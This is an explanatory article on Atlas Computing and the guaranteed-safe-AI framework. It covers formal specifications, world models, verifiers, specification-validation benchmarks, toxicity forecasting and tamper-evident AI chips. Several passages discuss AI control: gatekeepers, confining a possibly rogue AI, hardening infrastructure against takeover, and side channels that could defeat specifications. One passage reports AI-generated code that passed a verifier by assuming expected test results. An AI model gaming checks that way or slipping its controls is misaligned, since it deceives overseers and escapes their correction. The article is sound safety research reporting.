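# Atlas Computing and the "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" framework

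## The 2024 framework and Atlas Computing's starting point

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its effects, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve other researchers defined the family in the May 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Atlas Computing is a small nonprofit that Evan Miyazono, an applied physicist by training, founded in October 2023 to turn the same design into usable tools. It is unrelated to ATLAS, an Amazon Web Services and Cambridge project that generates verified code.

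### Specifications and proofs

The framework's central idea comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification for every input the specification covers. For example, the formal specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers might require that, for any list, the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers in the original. The proof is a series of logical steps showing that the program's code meets that requirement, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm every step mechanically.

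Testing gives weaker knowledge than a proof, which can cover every possible input at once. A tester runs the program on some lists and inspects the results, but learns nothing certain about the other lists. Trying every input is rarely feasible. A function that takes just two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to get through them.

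A proof cannot show that the specification was the right one. Suppose the programmer forgets to require that a sorting program's output contain the original numbers. A program that always returns an empty list would then provably satisfy the specification, because an empty list counts as sorted. Checking that a specification matches what its writers intended is a separate task called specification validation, and much of Atlas's later work on software concerns it.

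Engineers have used formal verification on real systems for years. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page brief, cites seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), and CompCert, a verified compiler. It also cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which an autonomous aircraft stayed secure while a hostile test team with physical access attacked it. Because of the cost, most developers have used formal verification only for small or critical components. In the one project for which the brief gives a figure, verified code cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code. Atlas Computing expected AI to remove the cost obstacle "in years not decades".

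### What the paper asks for

Dalrymple and his co-authors wanted this kind of assurance for AI systems that act in the world. Their paper defines a GS AI system as one whose safety specification, world model and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee (Definition 3.1).

The safety specification states mathematically which effects or behaviours are acceptable. It is broader than the reward function used to train an AI system. For instance, it can forbid the system to copy itself to another computer or to communicate outside certain channels. People may write it by hand, or an AI system may draft it. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the simplest case, it produces a formal proof. If a full proof is not feasible, it can instead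 prove that the probability of a violation stays below some bound or, as a weaker guarantee, that the system converges towards compliance as its data or computing power grows.

In symbols, a bounded guarantee for an AI system π might read

P_M(π violates the specification) ≤ ε, for every world model M in a set 𝓜.

The small number ε is the tolerated risk. Using a set of models guards against any one of them being wrong, provided the set includes one that is close enough to the truth.

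Ordinary software verification often doesn't need a world model, because the specification concerns only what the program outputs for a given input. Physical safety depends on outcomes in the world. "The controller never sends a command above this voltage" can be verified from the controller's code alone. But "the controller never blacks out a hospital" also depends on cables, generators and demand, and it can't be stated precisely without a mathematical description of the grid. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), makes the same distinction. It says that some useful properties, such as a classifier's resistance to maliciously altered inputs, can be specified using only inputs and outputs, but that no kind of physical safety can.

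The guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the specification, but it should represent its own uncertainty. A monitor can also check the deployed system for signs that reality has departed from the model, and switch the AI to a safe mode if it finds any. These measures reduce the guarantee's dependence on the model but do not eliminate it. The world model can be separate from any world model inside the AI system, so the approach does not require first working out how to interpret a neural network's internal workings.

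### Ladders of assurance

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component on its own scale, from crude to refined. The scale for world models runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Level 4 requires models formally proven to be sound simplifications of physical law. Level 5 uses no particular model, because the guarantee holds in all possible worlds.

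"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. A narrow application can use a much simpler one, perhaps a short list of forbidden effects, but a list cautious enough to exclude every harm may also exclude every useful action.

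The scale for verifiers has the most levels, running from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, the lower levels above it are forms of testing, and level 10 is a formal proof. Strong guarantees, by the paper's standard, need levels 8 to 10. Dalrymple aimed the machine-learning part of his programme at levels 7 to 9, after widening it to include methods whose estimates become correct only in the limit. Level 7 falls just short of the paper's standard, which suggests how demanding the upper levels are.

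A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI system behaves well inside the simulator, which may be wrong.

### Why testing is not enough

Most developers check the safety of AI models by testing them, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues for climbing these ladders because such testing is limited. The argument is clearest in Dalrymple's programme plan. An evaluation, or eval, gives a model a finite set of prompts, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. An unsafe answer proves that a problem exists, but a clean result is very little evidence about the millions of other prompts that users will write. Users also build scaffolding, programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, and the number of possible scaffolds grows even faster than the number of possible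 prompts. In red-teaming, skilled people use their ingenuity to provoke the worst behaviour they can, but they are few and cannot try everything.

This is the sorting program's problem on a larger scale. The logic is hard to dispute, since no finite sample of behaviour can guarantee how a system will always behave. It is less clear whether a proof does better in practice. A test runs on the actual system and can reveal a fault that nobody thought to model, while a proof inherits every mistake in its world model and specification. Someone still has to test the world model against reality. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" therefore places GS AI within a portfolio of safety methods and argues that partial successes would be useful even if the full programme fell short. The usefulness of partial success matters a good deal for Atlas, which never had the means to attempt the full programme.

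### From the Open Agency Architecture to Atlas

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" lists no author affiliated with Atlas, which was founded seven months before the paper came out. The two are connected through Dalrymple, who had worked closely with Miyazono at Protocol Labs, the company that created the file-sharing network IPFS and the storage network Filecoin. Miyazono led a venture studio there that supported Dalrymple while he wrote the first proposal for a design called the Open Agency Architecture. By Miyazono's account, Dalrymple and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, jointly suggested that he start what became Atlas.

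Dalrymple published the design under the name davidad in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do. Some AI services build a model of the world from scientific data, and others help people express what they want in that model's formal language. A planner searches for policies that do well against both. A verified simulator then looks for ways each policy could go wrong, and stakeholders review the result before any policy acts in real time. The design already contains the main parts of the 2024 framework. It also includes many political mechanisms, such as a "bargaining solver" that picks a compromise among the stakeholders.

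The plan rested on several hypotheses that Dalrymple stated openly. One was that people could come to understand a sufficiently detailed world model as well as they understand existing science. Another was that some readable set of features could serve as a proxy for safety, so that keeping them all near zero would make catastrophe unlikely. A third was that checking trained policies against such a model would become feasible soon enough to matter. If any hypothesis failed, he expected the failure to show before deployment and make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is reassuring if nobody manages to find a proof, but less so if the world model is subtly wrong, because a proof relative to that model would still succeed.

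davidad also took up an objection that bears directly on Atlas. It held that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long, so there is little reason to trust a specification more than informal human judgement. He replied that informal judgement is itself inconsistent, and that written laws have done much to reduce harm. As for the difficulty of reading specifications, he could only hope that the best formal descriptions would turn out to be compact, that something like code review would work for them, and that AI assistants, used with great care, would help. Tools for writing and questioning specifications would fill this gap in the design.

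At first, some people expected Atlas to host the architecture. Lakin's wiki entry *Atlas Computing* (December 2023) described it as a nonprofit "intended to house" the design. The AI Alignment Forum's *Open Agency Architecture* entry repeats the description and names the researcher Eric Drexler alongside Dalrymple as an originator of the architecture. Wiki entries are weak evidence of an organisation's plans, but Atlas's own profile in a Protocol Labs directory, PL Network's *Atlas Computing Initiative*, also presents the architecture as the way people will show that a system has safety properties. In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to his original post saying that his ARIA plan had largely superseded the draft and that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun. A public agency now backed the design, and Atlas needed a different role.

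### The loop in Atlas's announcement

Miyazono (2024) described that role in *Announcing Atlas Computing*, published on 12 April 2024, a month before the GS AI paper appeared. He reported that the organisation had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder. It had no office and two staff, Miyazono as chief executive and Daniel Windham as software lead. Atlas Computing may not yet have received all of the money. Six weeks earlier, in *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) had listed $800,000 in grants from the fund as "in-flight", and Atlas Computing's public ledger shows contributions from Protocol Labs totalling $250,000, starting in May 2024.

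The architecture in *Announcing Atlas Computing* is much smaller than Dalrymple's 2022 architecture. First, a user, who may be a person, a group or an institution, writes a specification. It doesn't have to capture everything the user wants, and a list of baseline safety requirements is enough. In the terms of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, this is the safety specification, at one of the middle levels.

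Next the user checks the specification with non-learned tools, which are conventional programs not trained on data. Such a tool might show the user an example that the specification permits, so that the user can decide whether they meant to permit it. This could reveal, for instance, that the faulty sorting specification allows an empty list. None of the paper's components performs this specification validation automatically, because a verifier takes the specification as given. Keeping learned models out of this step also prevents a persuasive but mistaken chatbot from talking the user into a bad specification.

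A separate AI, the one whose work needs a guarantee, then generates candidate solutions, each with evidence that it satisfies the specification. Nobody has to trust this AI, which can be powerful but unreliable, because checking a proof is routine even when finding one takes great ingenuity. Dalrymple relied on the same difference at ARIA, where he planned to have frontier models write proofs and a formally verified checker examine them.

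Finally, software checks the evidence automatically to establish whether the solution has the required properties. This software corresponds to the paper's verifier, or at least to the part of it that people must be able to trust. Miyazono contrasted this with the usual way of using general-purpose AI systems, in which a person reviews each proposed solution by hand or nobody reviews it.

The architecture has no separate step for the world model, which is mentioned only in passing. The architecture expresses goals as states of this model, then uses the model to predict the impact of any policies an AI proposes. For software the omission matters little, because a programming language has exact rules that can serve most of the purposes of a world model. For physical systems, the model is likely to be the hardest part. Atlas chose to start with one domain of each kind: AI tools for formal verification,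 and a specification language for biochemistry that it planned to develop around toxicity forecasts.

Miyazono presented all this as compatible with existing safety methods. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write principles and a language model judges whether outputs conform to them. He compared the people to legislators and the language model to an executive and judiciary, needed because the laws are nuanced and subjective. Atlas would add an objective baseline, enforced by a non-learned checker, and he suggested that this could be seen as a variation or subset of Constitutional AI. "Subset" seems a stretch, since Atlas removes the learned judge. But the two methods work together well enough if the checker handles whatever users can formalise and the language model handles the rest.

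He related evaluations to the world model. Some evaluation researchers look for measures of whether outputs are safe, and Atlas hoped they would also consider measures defined on the predicted state of the world. Perhaps the most closely related field is scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work exceeds humans' capacity to review it. With automatic checks against a baseline specification, human reviewers would only have to consider questions the specification does not settle.

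### Dividing the work with Dalrymple

ARIA was offering £59 million over four years for the Safeguarded AI programme. Miyazono said in the announcement that Atlas had received none of ARIA's money and that Dalrymple was not an Atlas employee. He described the two efforts as complementary. Dalrymple would use cyber-physical systems such as the UK electricity grid to answer foundational questions about specifications, models and verification. Dalrymple's original plan centred on a gatekeeper, a verified system that a powerful AI's outputs must pass through before they take effect. Atlas would look for tools that people could build with existing techniques, make prototypes, and find users for them.

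Atlas's plans partly overlapped with Dalrymple's at ARIA. Dalrymple had reserved one of his three technical areas for applications, aiming to get an organisation to run a safeguarded system in production. He also planned a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications. Atlas differed mostly in timing and scale. Its tools were not to depend on any result from ARIA, and they were meant to solve problems of user experience and adoption early, so that there would be a market for Dalrymple's results when they came. Miyazono gave the example of a frontier laboratory supplying government departments with a specification-based review tool. Officials already used to that tool would be easier to persuade to adopt a more powerful successor.

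In his February update, Miyazono had described the strategy as offering quantitative guarantees in limited domains first, as other branches of engineering do, and filling in the gaps between domains later. If progress stopped halfway, people would still have better tools for reviewing what AI systems produce. Atlas planned to hand each project to a start-up or a focused research organization (FRO) once the project was far enough along. An FRO is a time-limited nonprofit team that builds one research tool or dataset too large for a single academic laboratory.

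## Software: writing and checking formal specifications

Atlas began with software mainly because of security. In its two-page brief, it warned that AI code generators might suddenly become able to patch vulnerabilities and write exploits at the same time, which would help attackers more because patches take time to deploy. Coding assistants were already speeding up programming without making it safer. In one experiment cited in the brief, GitHub's Copilot cut the time needed for a project by 55%, while in a 2022 study people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. The warning about exploits now looks well founded. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a later essay on which Miyazono gave feedback, coding agents can help find exploits in smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain), including live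 contracts worth millions of dollars.

Verification looked like a remedy because verified software had already withstood determined attackers. A member of the HACMS project's red team said that if defenders fully deployed the project's technology, attackers might not even be able to imagine a way to try to get in. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel also had users who thought the reliability was worth the price.

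On that price, the brief's single estimate of a twofold cost looks optimistic. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* has less encouraging figures. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code, and the limited data suggest that effort grows with the square of a program's size. A program of n lines would then need roughly

20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

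By this formula, 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The formula extrapolates from one project and omits the effort of writing the specification, but it gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to contribute.

Atlas wanted four kinds of tool: tools to generate specifications from natural language; tools to help people understand and compare specifications and find edge cases in them; tools to write programs from specifications with little human input; and tools to supply proofs or other evidence that the programs comply. These would also make maintenance easier, because when a program's dependencies changed, a tool could generate a new version from the old specification.

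### The framework applied to code

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) includes two software projects among its examples. Example 4.1 is translating code from one language to another, such as C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain classes of security vulnerability. The world model consists only of conditions on the program's inputs and a threat model, a description of what an attacker can and cannot do.

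In Example 4.6, an AI "software engineer" replaces old code with a verified version and works out the specification with stakeholders. The paper describes the world model as the process of inferring from the old code what it was supposed to do. This is an odd use of the term, since a program's purpose belongs in its specification, and it suggests that software tasks need little world modeling.

For a program f that only computes an output from an input, the guarantee reduces to

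for every input x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, f(x)).

The precondition, Pre, defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition, Post, defines which outputs are acceptable for a given input. Here, the tolerated risk from the framework's general form is zero, and a condition on inputs replaces the set of world models.

The paper doesn't assign these examples levels on its ladders, so the levels given here are a matter of judgement. The world model is plausibly at level 4 or 5, because the proof holds whatever happens around the program, as long as the inputs meet the precondition and the compiler and hardware work properly. A threat model weakens this case somewhat, since people can misjudge attackers. A machine-checked proof puts the verifier at level 9, or at 10 if people can also understand the proof. The specification is lower, at level 3 if people write it by hand for a few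 limited properties, or level 5 if an AI drafts the parts and people audit them all. On this reading, specifications had the most room for improvement, and Atlas came to concentrate on them.

### From a roadmap to the Specification IDE

Atlas's first product was a roadmap of possible tools, written with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute. In the abstract of a talk about the project, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin promised simple demonstrations of what language models could do "out of the box". Lin also favoured correct-by-construction synthesis over letting a model write code token by token. Correct-by-construction synthesis builds a program in steps that each respect the specification.

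Miyazono soft-launched the roadmap in July 2024, with funding from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Under a new contract with Topos, Lin and Daniel Windham were to spend the rest of the year building prototypes based on the roadmap. Atlas also hired a product lead, Bogdan Stanciu, to make sure the tools solved real users' problems. That September, Lin (2024) still presented the roadmap in *Safety by Shared Synthesis* as a way to bring verification to critical infrastructure.

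Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for a fuller attempt. Its grant page, *Evan Miyazono*, describes an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications, which would help test the accuracy of AI systems that write code. Atlas called the tool the Specification IDE. An integrated development environment, or IDE, is a program in which developers write, run and correct code, and Atlas wanted something similar for specifications. In March 2025, Miyazono said the prototypes would start with natural-language descriptions of cryptography. He hoped to try the same method on other kinds of policy later.

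Cryptography was a sensible first target because published standards already describe the algorithms in detail, most of the algorithms simply turn an input into an output, and a small mistake can leak secret keys. Microsoft has since taken a similar approach with SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company's engineers turn an algorithm from a standard into a formal specification in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They then prove that the Rust code matches the specification, with AI agents helping to scale up the work.

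Atlas had hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant, but by mid-April 2025 Miyazono had spun him out early to pursue "moonshot autoformalization projects", ambitious attempts to translate informal language into formal statements automatically. Two part-timers joined the IDE project: Lin, who had left Topos and was returning briefly, and Alexandre Rademaker, later a co-author of Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues' *CSLib* (2026), a Lean library for computer science. The Beneficial AI Foundation also joined as a partner. Atlas would generate and validate specifications, and the foundation would verify that code met them.

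In updates from July 2024 to April 2025, Miyazono reported a completed roadmap, a funded project and a team working on it, promised prototypes and demos, and mentioned monthly reports to Schmidt Sciences. But the updates describe no finished tool, no cryptographic standard formalised by Atlas and no trial with users. Atlas still only hoped to extend the work to other kinds of policy. The best evidence about its approach therefore comes from other groups working on the same problem.

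### What a proof leaves unchecked

The faulty sorting specification shows what Atlas and the Beneficial AI Foundation were each supposed to do. It demands only ascending output:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A verifier would correctly accept a program that turns [3,1,2] into an empty list if the specification allowed that output, because verification checks only whether the program meets the specification.

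Some obvious fixes also fail. If the output must have the same length as the input, the program can return [0,0,0]. If every number in the output must also appear in the input, it can return [1,1,1]. The specification works if it also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that each number occurs equally often in both. For [3,1,2], only [1,2,3] is both a permutation and in ascending order.

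Specification validation is meant to find the missing requirement. A person who sees the input [3,1,2] next to an empty output will notice the problem immediately. Even the corrected specification leaves open whether a program that sorts payments by date should keep payments with the same date in their original order. That depends on what the user needs, so someone has to ask the user.

A specification can also be too strong. If it required strictly ascending output, no correct sorting program could satisfy it for [2,1,2]. This mistake is easier to notice than a specification that is too weak, because a correct program fails verification and somebody investigates, whereas with a weak specification everything appears to work. Researchers use "soundness" and "completeness" for the absence of these two mistakes, but they disagree about which is which, so "too weak" and "too strong" are clearer.

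Experts make the same mistake. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet an empty list always satisfies it. The fix was to also require that every common element appear in the result. The essay on cyber resilience cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real-world libraries, including an Amazon Web Services encryption library.

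Such cases support the objection that a proof inherits every error in its specification. The usual defence is that a specification is much shorter than the program, so people have less to check. That is true of sorting, but the same essay reports that for components of seL4, the specification grew roughly in proportion to the code.

### Testing the specification

Software can search for such errors before anyone writes the program. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, built this search into LeetProof, a system that writes specifications, programs and proofs in Lean. For each test case, LeetProof checks that the precondition admits the input and that the postcondition accepts the expected output. It then tries random alternative outputs to see whether the postcondition accepts any of them. Given the input [3,1,2] and the expected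 output [1,2,3], the search could find that the postcondition also accepts the empty list.

They applied the method to the reference specifications in two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. It exposed problems in 16 of VERINA's 189 entries (8.5%) when combined with an AI prover. Random testing alone exposed problems in 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries (11.2%). Testing found 13 of the 16 VERINA problems in nine minutes, while checking with the prover took about eight hours.

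This is very close to the non-learned checking in Atlas's 2024 architecture, and there is some evidence that leaving the checking to a language model would be worse. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) compiled model-written specifications into runnable programs and tested them on official test cases from a programming competition and on inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. A language model judge missed 26% of the failures these tests caught.

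But automatic testing can miss errors when a model writes both the specification and its tests, because the same mistake about the task can end up in both. In an evaluation of LeetProof's own specifications, seven with errors got past a language-model judge, and random testing caught only two of them. Three of the other five were wrong in unusual cases, and the test cases, which a model had also written, happened to fit the same mistaken limits.

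At some point the user has to say what the program should do, and Lahiri reports encouraging results from TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which outputs are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and asked developers to judge individual tests rather than formal specifications, but it supports Atlas's expectation that people can clarify what they want by looking at examples, without reading formulas.

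Old code is a less reliable guide to intent. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that language models wrote for incorrect programs. The models produced a syntactically correct specification that was judged consistent with the natural-language requirement for only about a quarter of those programs. Sometimes the model appeared to fit the specification to the program's faulty behaviour. This could be a serious problem for a project like Example 4.6, which infers a program's purpose from legacy code, because the replacement might reproduce an old bug and be proved correct against a specification that includes it.

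Code described as "verified" may not have been proved to compute the right result. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes AI-generated code that passed the verifier of Dafny, a language designed for verification. The verifier assumed the expected test results instead of proving them. It proved that the code terminated and met some other basic conditions, but it proved no general statement about what the code should compute.

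### Are specifications now the harder part?

In the most direct comparison, AI models were still worse at writing proofs than specifications in May 2026. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, using the Verus verifier. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.16% and complete proofs for 13.82%. It produced all three for 6.76% of the problems.

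Agents that can run tools and revise their drafts may do better on specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, succeeded on 77.8% of Agarwal and colleagues' 581 tasks, which also used Verus. The other frontier models succeeded on 51.1% to 57.8%. LeetProof did better still on VERINA, where, by its developers' count, only 5 of its 188 specifications departed from the intended meaning. An AI prover confirmed that 150 were equivalent to the reference specifications, and the developers judged the rest by hand.

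Proofs become much easier when a system divides the work well and can call on a specialised prover. With GPT-5.2 and a budget of $5 per problem, LeetProof wrote and fully proved programs for 28 of 50 problems. For another 18, it produced a program but not a complete proof, and an AI prover called Aristotle then completed all 18 proofs. LeetProof produced no acceptable program for the other four. These were small exercises, and 15 of them had informed the system's design, so the results don't contradict VeriContest's. But they suggest that VeriContest's low proof score partly reflects how the models were working. Provers have also continued to improve.

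A proof checker rejects every faulty proof, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds, and more computing power allows more attempts. For specifications, however, Lahiri points out that the user is the only authority on correctness. Kim (2026), in a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, called validation "the new bottleneck in AI". On the present evidence, specifications are easier than proofs for AI to write but harder for anyone to check. This difference will matter more if Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is right that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, where most developers have never written a specification.

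### Where specifications run out

These benchmarks mostly consist of small functions with clear purposes. Quinn Dougherty, a formal verification researcher, argues that specifications are suited to functions like these. A pure function computes an output from its input and has no other effect, so a sufficiently expressive logic can capture what people want from it. Dougherty does not think a formula can capture human values in the same way, because a powerful AI system optimising against it would find and exploit the gaps. Dougherty also considers proving things about neural networks themselves a dead end, because a method that researchers tried on toy models would take too many resources to use on anything like a state-of-the-art one.

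That leaves two uses for AI safety. Engineers could harden critical infrastructure, making it more difficult for a rogue AI system to take over. People could also confine an AI system so that it affects the world only through code it has proved to meet their specification. Dougherty presents both as layers of defence that can fail. An attacker might still use a side channel that the specification doesn't cover, such as the time or power a computation takes.

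Much ordinary software is also difficult to specify. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,413 tests from real Python projects, each checking a general property on many generated inputs. An AI pipeline translated 2,623 of them (35%) into Lean, producing 9,415 specifications. The pipeline had to model Python in Lean, infer the property each test expressed and handle side effects. A better pipeline would presumably translate more of these tests, but most code has no such tests to start from.

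Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of Dougherty's argument. They warn that a stand-in for a concept such as harm may track people's judgements in normal situations but diverge from them once an AI system optimises for it. They reply that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise their goals somehow, and that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases in which two candidates differ. That help may be enough for sorting, because anyone can decide whether an empty list is acceptable. But people disagree about whether particular cases count as harm, and showing them more examples may only reveal the disagreement.

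The difficulty also affects Atlas's wider ambitions. In April 2025, Miyazono reported "a little preliminary interest" in formalising policies outside software so that AI systems would follow rules. A ban on sending customer records outside a company's network, for example, could become a precise condition on what a program transmits. But a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a very detailed model of the world in which people act on the advice.

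## Biology and computer chips: applying the framework to physical systems

Biochemistry, the other domain Atlas chose to start with, lacks the exact rules of a programming language, so anyone who wants a guarantee about a molecule first has to model what it does in a body. Atlas planned a competition to improve such models, and in mid-2024 it took up a project on computer chips that enforce rules on the people using them.

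### A competition to forecast toxicity

In *Announcing Atlas Computing*, Miyazono proposed a toxicity-forecasting competition modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. They give competitors only the amino-acid sequences, then score the predictions against the real structures. Competitors can't look up the answers, so a good score is strong evidence that their method works.

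Miyazono hoped the contest would produce better forecasts and also show that people could build a useful, objective specification language for a physical system. He thought a list of bioactivity parameters could serve as one. A bioactivity parameter is a measurable effect of a substance on living matter, such as how strongly it binds to a particular protein.

An earlier contest gives an idea of what such a list might contain. In 2014 NCATS, a US government research centre, ran the Tox21 challenge, whose training data recorded whether each chemical was active (1) or inactive (0) in a series of laboratory tests. One test concerned p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. With k tests of this kind, a specification for a new molecule m might read

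P(m is active in test i) ≤ tᵢ, for every i from 1 to k.

People would choose the limits tᵢ, and the world model would predict the test results from the molecule's structure. Nobody would have to define "toxic", and a laboratory could settle any dispute about a single parameter. But a molecule could pass every test and still cause a harm that none of them covers, much as an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order.

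"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives a more ambitious example (4.7), in which an AI "bioengineering agent" examines a nucleic acid sequence before anyone synthesises it and verifies that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The specification is to reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those likely to benefit health. The world model covers the whole relationship between molecular structure and disease. Atlas's list of measurements would be far easier to model but would miss part of the danger, since a harmless substance can be an ingredient of something lethal.

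The competition seems never to have started. The proposal was meant for Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs. In February 2024, Miyazono described it as "on the back burner for another month or two", but finding money and a leader for it was one of Atlas's top goals for the year, and the April announcement still included it. Miyazono's updates of July 2024 and March 2025 do not mention it, and there is no later public record of a grant, a leader or a contest.

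A toxicity prediction contest was still needed. After Tox21, researchers added its data to larger benchmarks and altered some of it, so it is unclear how much toxicity prediction has improved since. Other contests have gone ahead without any visible link to Atlas. *Enhancing Transthyretin Binding Affinity Prediction with a Consensus Model* (Pan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes work for one of these, the Tox24 challenge. The team combined three models to predict how strongly chemicals bind to transthyretin, a protein that transports thyroid hormone. This is only one of the many bioactivity parameters that a specification language would need.

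### How errors in the world model add up

A contest with hidden answers would also have measured how often the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for why this matters. Suppose that a policy provably meets its specification over n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. In the real world, the policy then meets the specification with probability at least

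(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof applies for as long as the model stays right. The model is right at all of the first n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, provided that its chance of error at each step is at most ε given that it has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall error rate at each step, and errors may depend on one another in any way, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε.

If the model is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) and n = 1,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of avoiding harm. With ε = 0.000001 and the same n, the figure is about 99.9%. The actual chance may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

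Programs are at the favourable end of this range. A processor almost always follows the rules of the programming language. If it made one error in 10¹⁵ operations, a proof about a billion operations would still hold with probability 99.9999%. For toxicity, each molecule the system approves can count as one step. A model that was wrong about one approved molecule in a hundred would support a guarantee of 99% for one molecule, 90% for ten and 37% for a hundred.

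Better models would help, but showing that a model is good enough takes a lot of testing. A laboratory would need about three million random tests without an error to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. Even then, the result would hold only for molecules like those in the tests. An AI system that searches for molecules the model predicts are safe will tend to find those for which the prediction is wrong.

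### Rules built into AI chips

Atlas's second physical project began in July 2024, when Miyazono announced that Mehmet Sencan would spend three months prototyping "Hardware Enabled Governors". Miyazono compared them to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't post an inspector beside every atom of uranium, but he thought an equivalent might be possible for GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. Minutes from the Open Compute Project (OCP, 2024), which develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, list Sencan as Atlas's representative at a meeting on 1 October.

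Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, were working on the same idea. They helped write *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which describes a design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG chip contains a secure processor that checks every instruction against a set of rules before the main processor can run it. A rule might cap the size of a training run or require a licence for computations above a certain size. The parties to an agreement can use cryptography to update the rules together. If anyone tampers with the chip, it disables itself. In *flex HEGs memo* (2024), supporters of the idea predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

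The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, most of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The grants included $778,000 for a project on security layers and $564,000 for one on standards infrastructure, both at Earendil, LLC, the company into which Atlas was spinning out its chip work. Earendil's total of $1,342,000 was about a third of the round, the largest share of any organisation, and more than Atlas itself had raised by April 2024.

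In his March 2025 update, Miyazono wrote that Earendil would mainly produce technical design specifications and "cleanroom recipes" for security layers, meaning instructions for making them in a chip laboratory. He would stay on as a senior adviser. Earendil has no publicly known output. This is weak evidence that its work on security layers failed, because the fund normally required grantees to publish their work but allowed exceptions for components that reveal tampering, where publication might help attackers. There is less reason to keep the standards project secret.

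The chip project addresses an assumption in the framework's own Example 4.5, where an AI system allocates computing power in a data centre, subject to business agreements, legal limits on computation and security requirements. The example's world model includes cryptographically secured hardware, so any proof about the AI system assumes that the hardware works. Earendil set out to help make that assumption true, which did not require an AI system to allocate computing power.

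Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, went further in a 2023 paper on provably safe systems. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, using the proofs about the parts to verify each system. The plan was partly a response to attacks that broke formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. With such components, engineers could build AI chips that provably work only in certain places or until a certain date.

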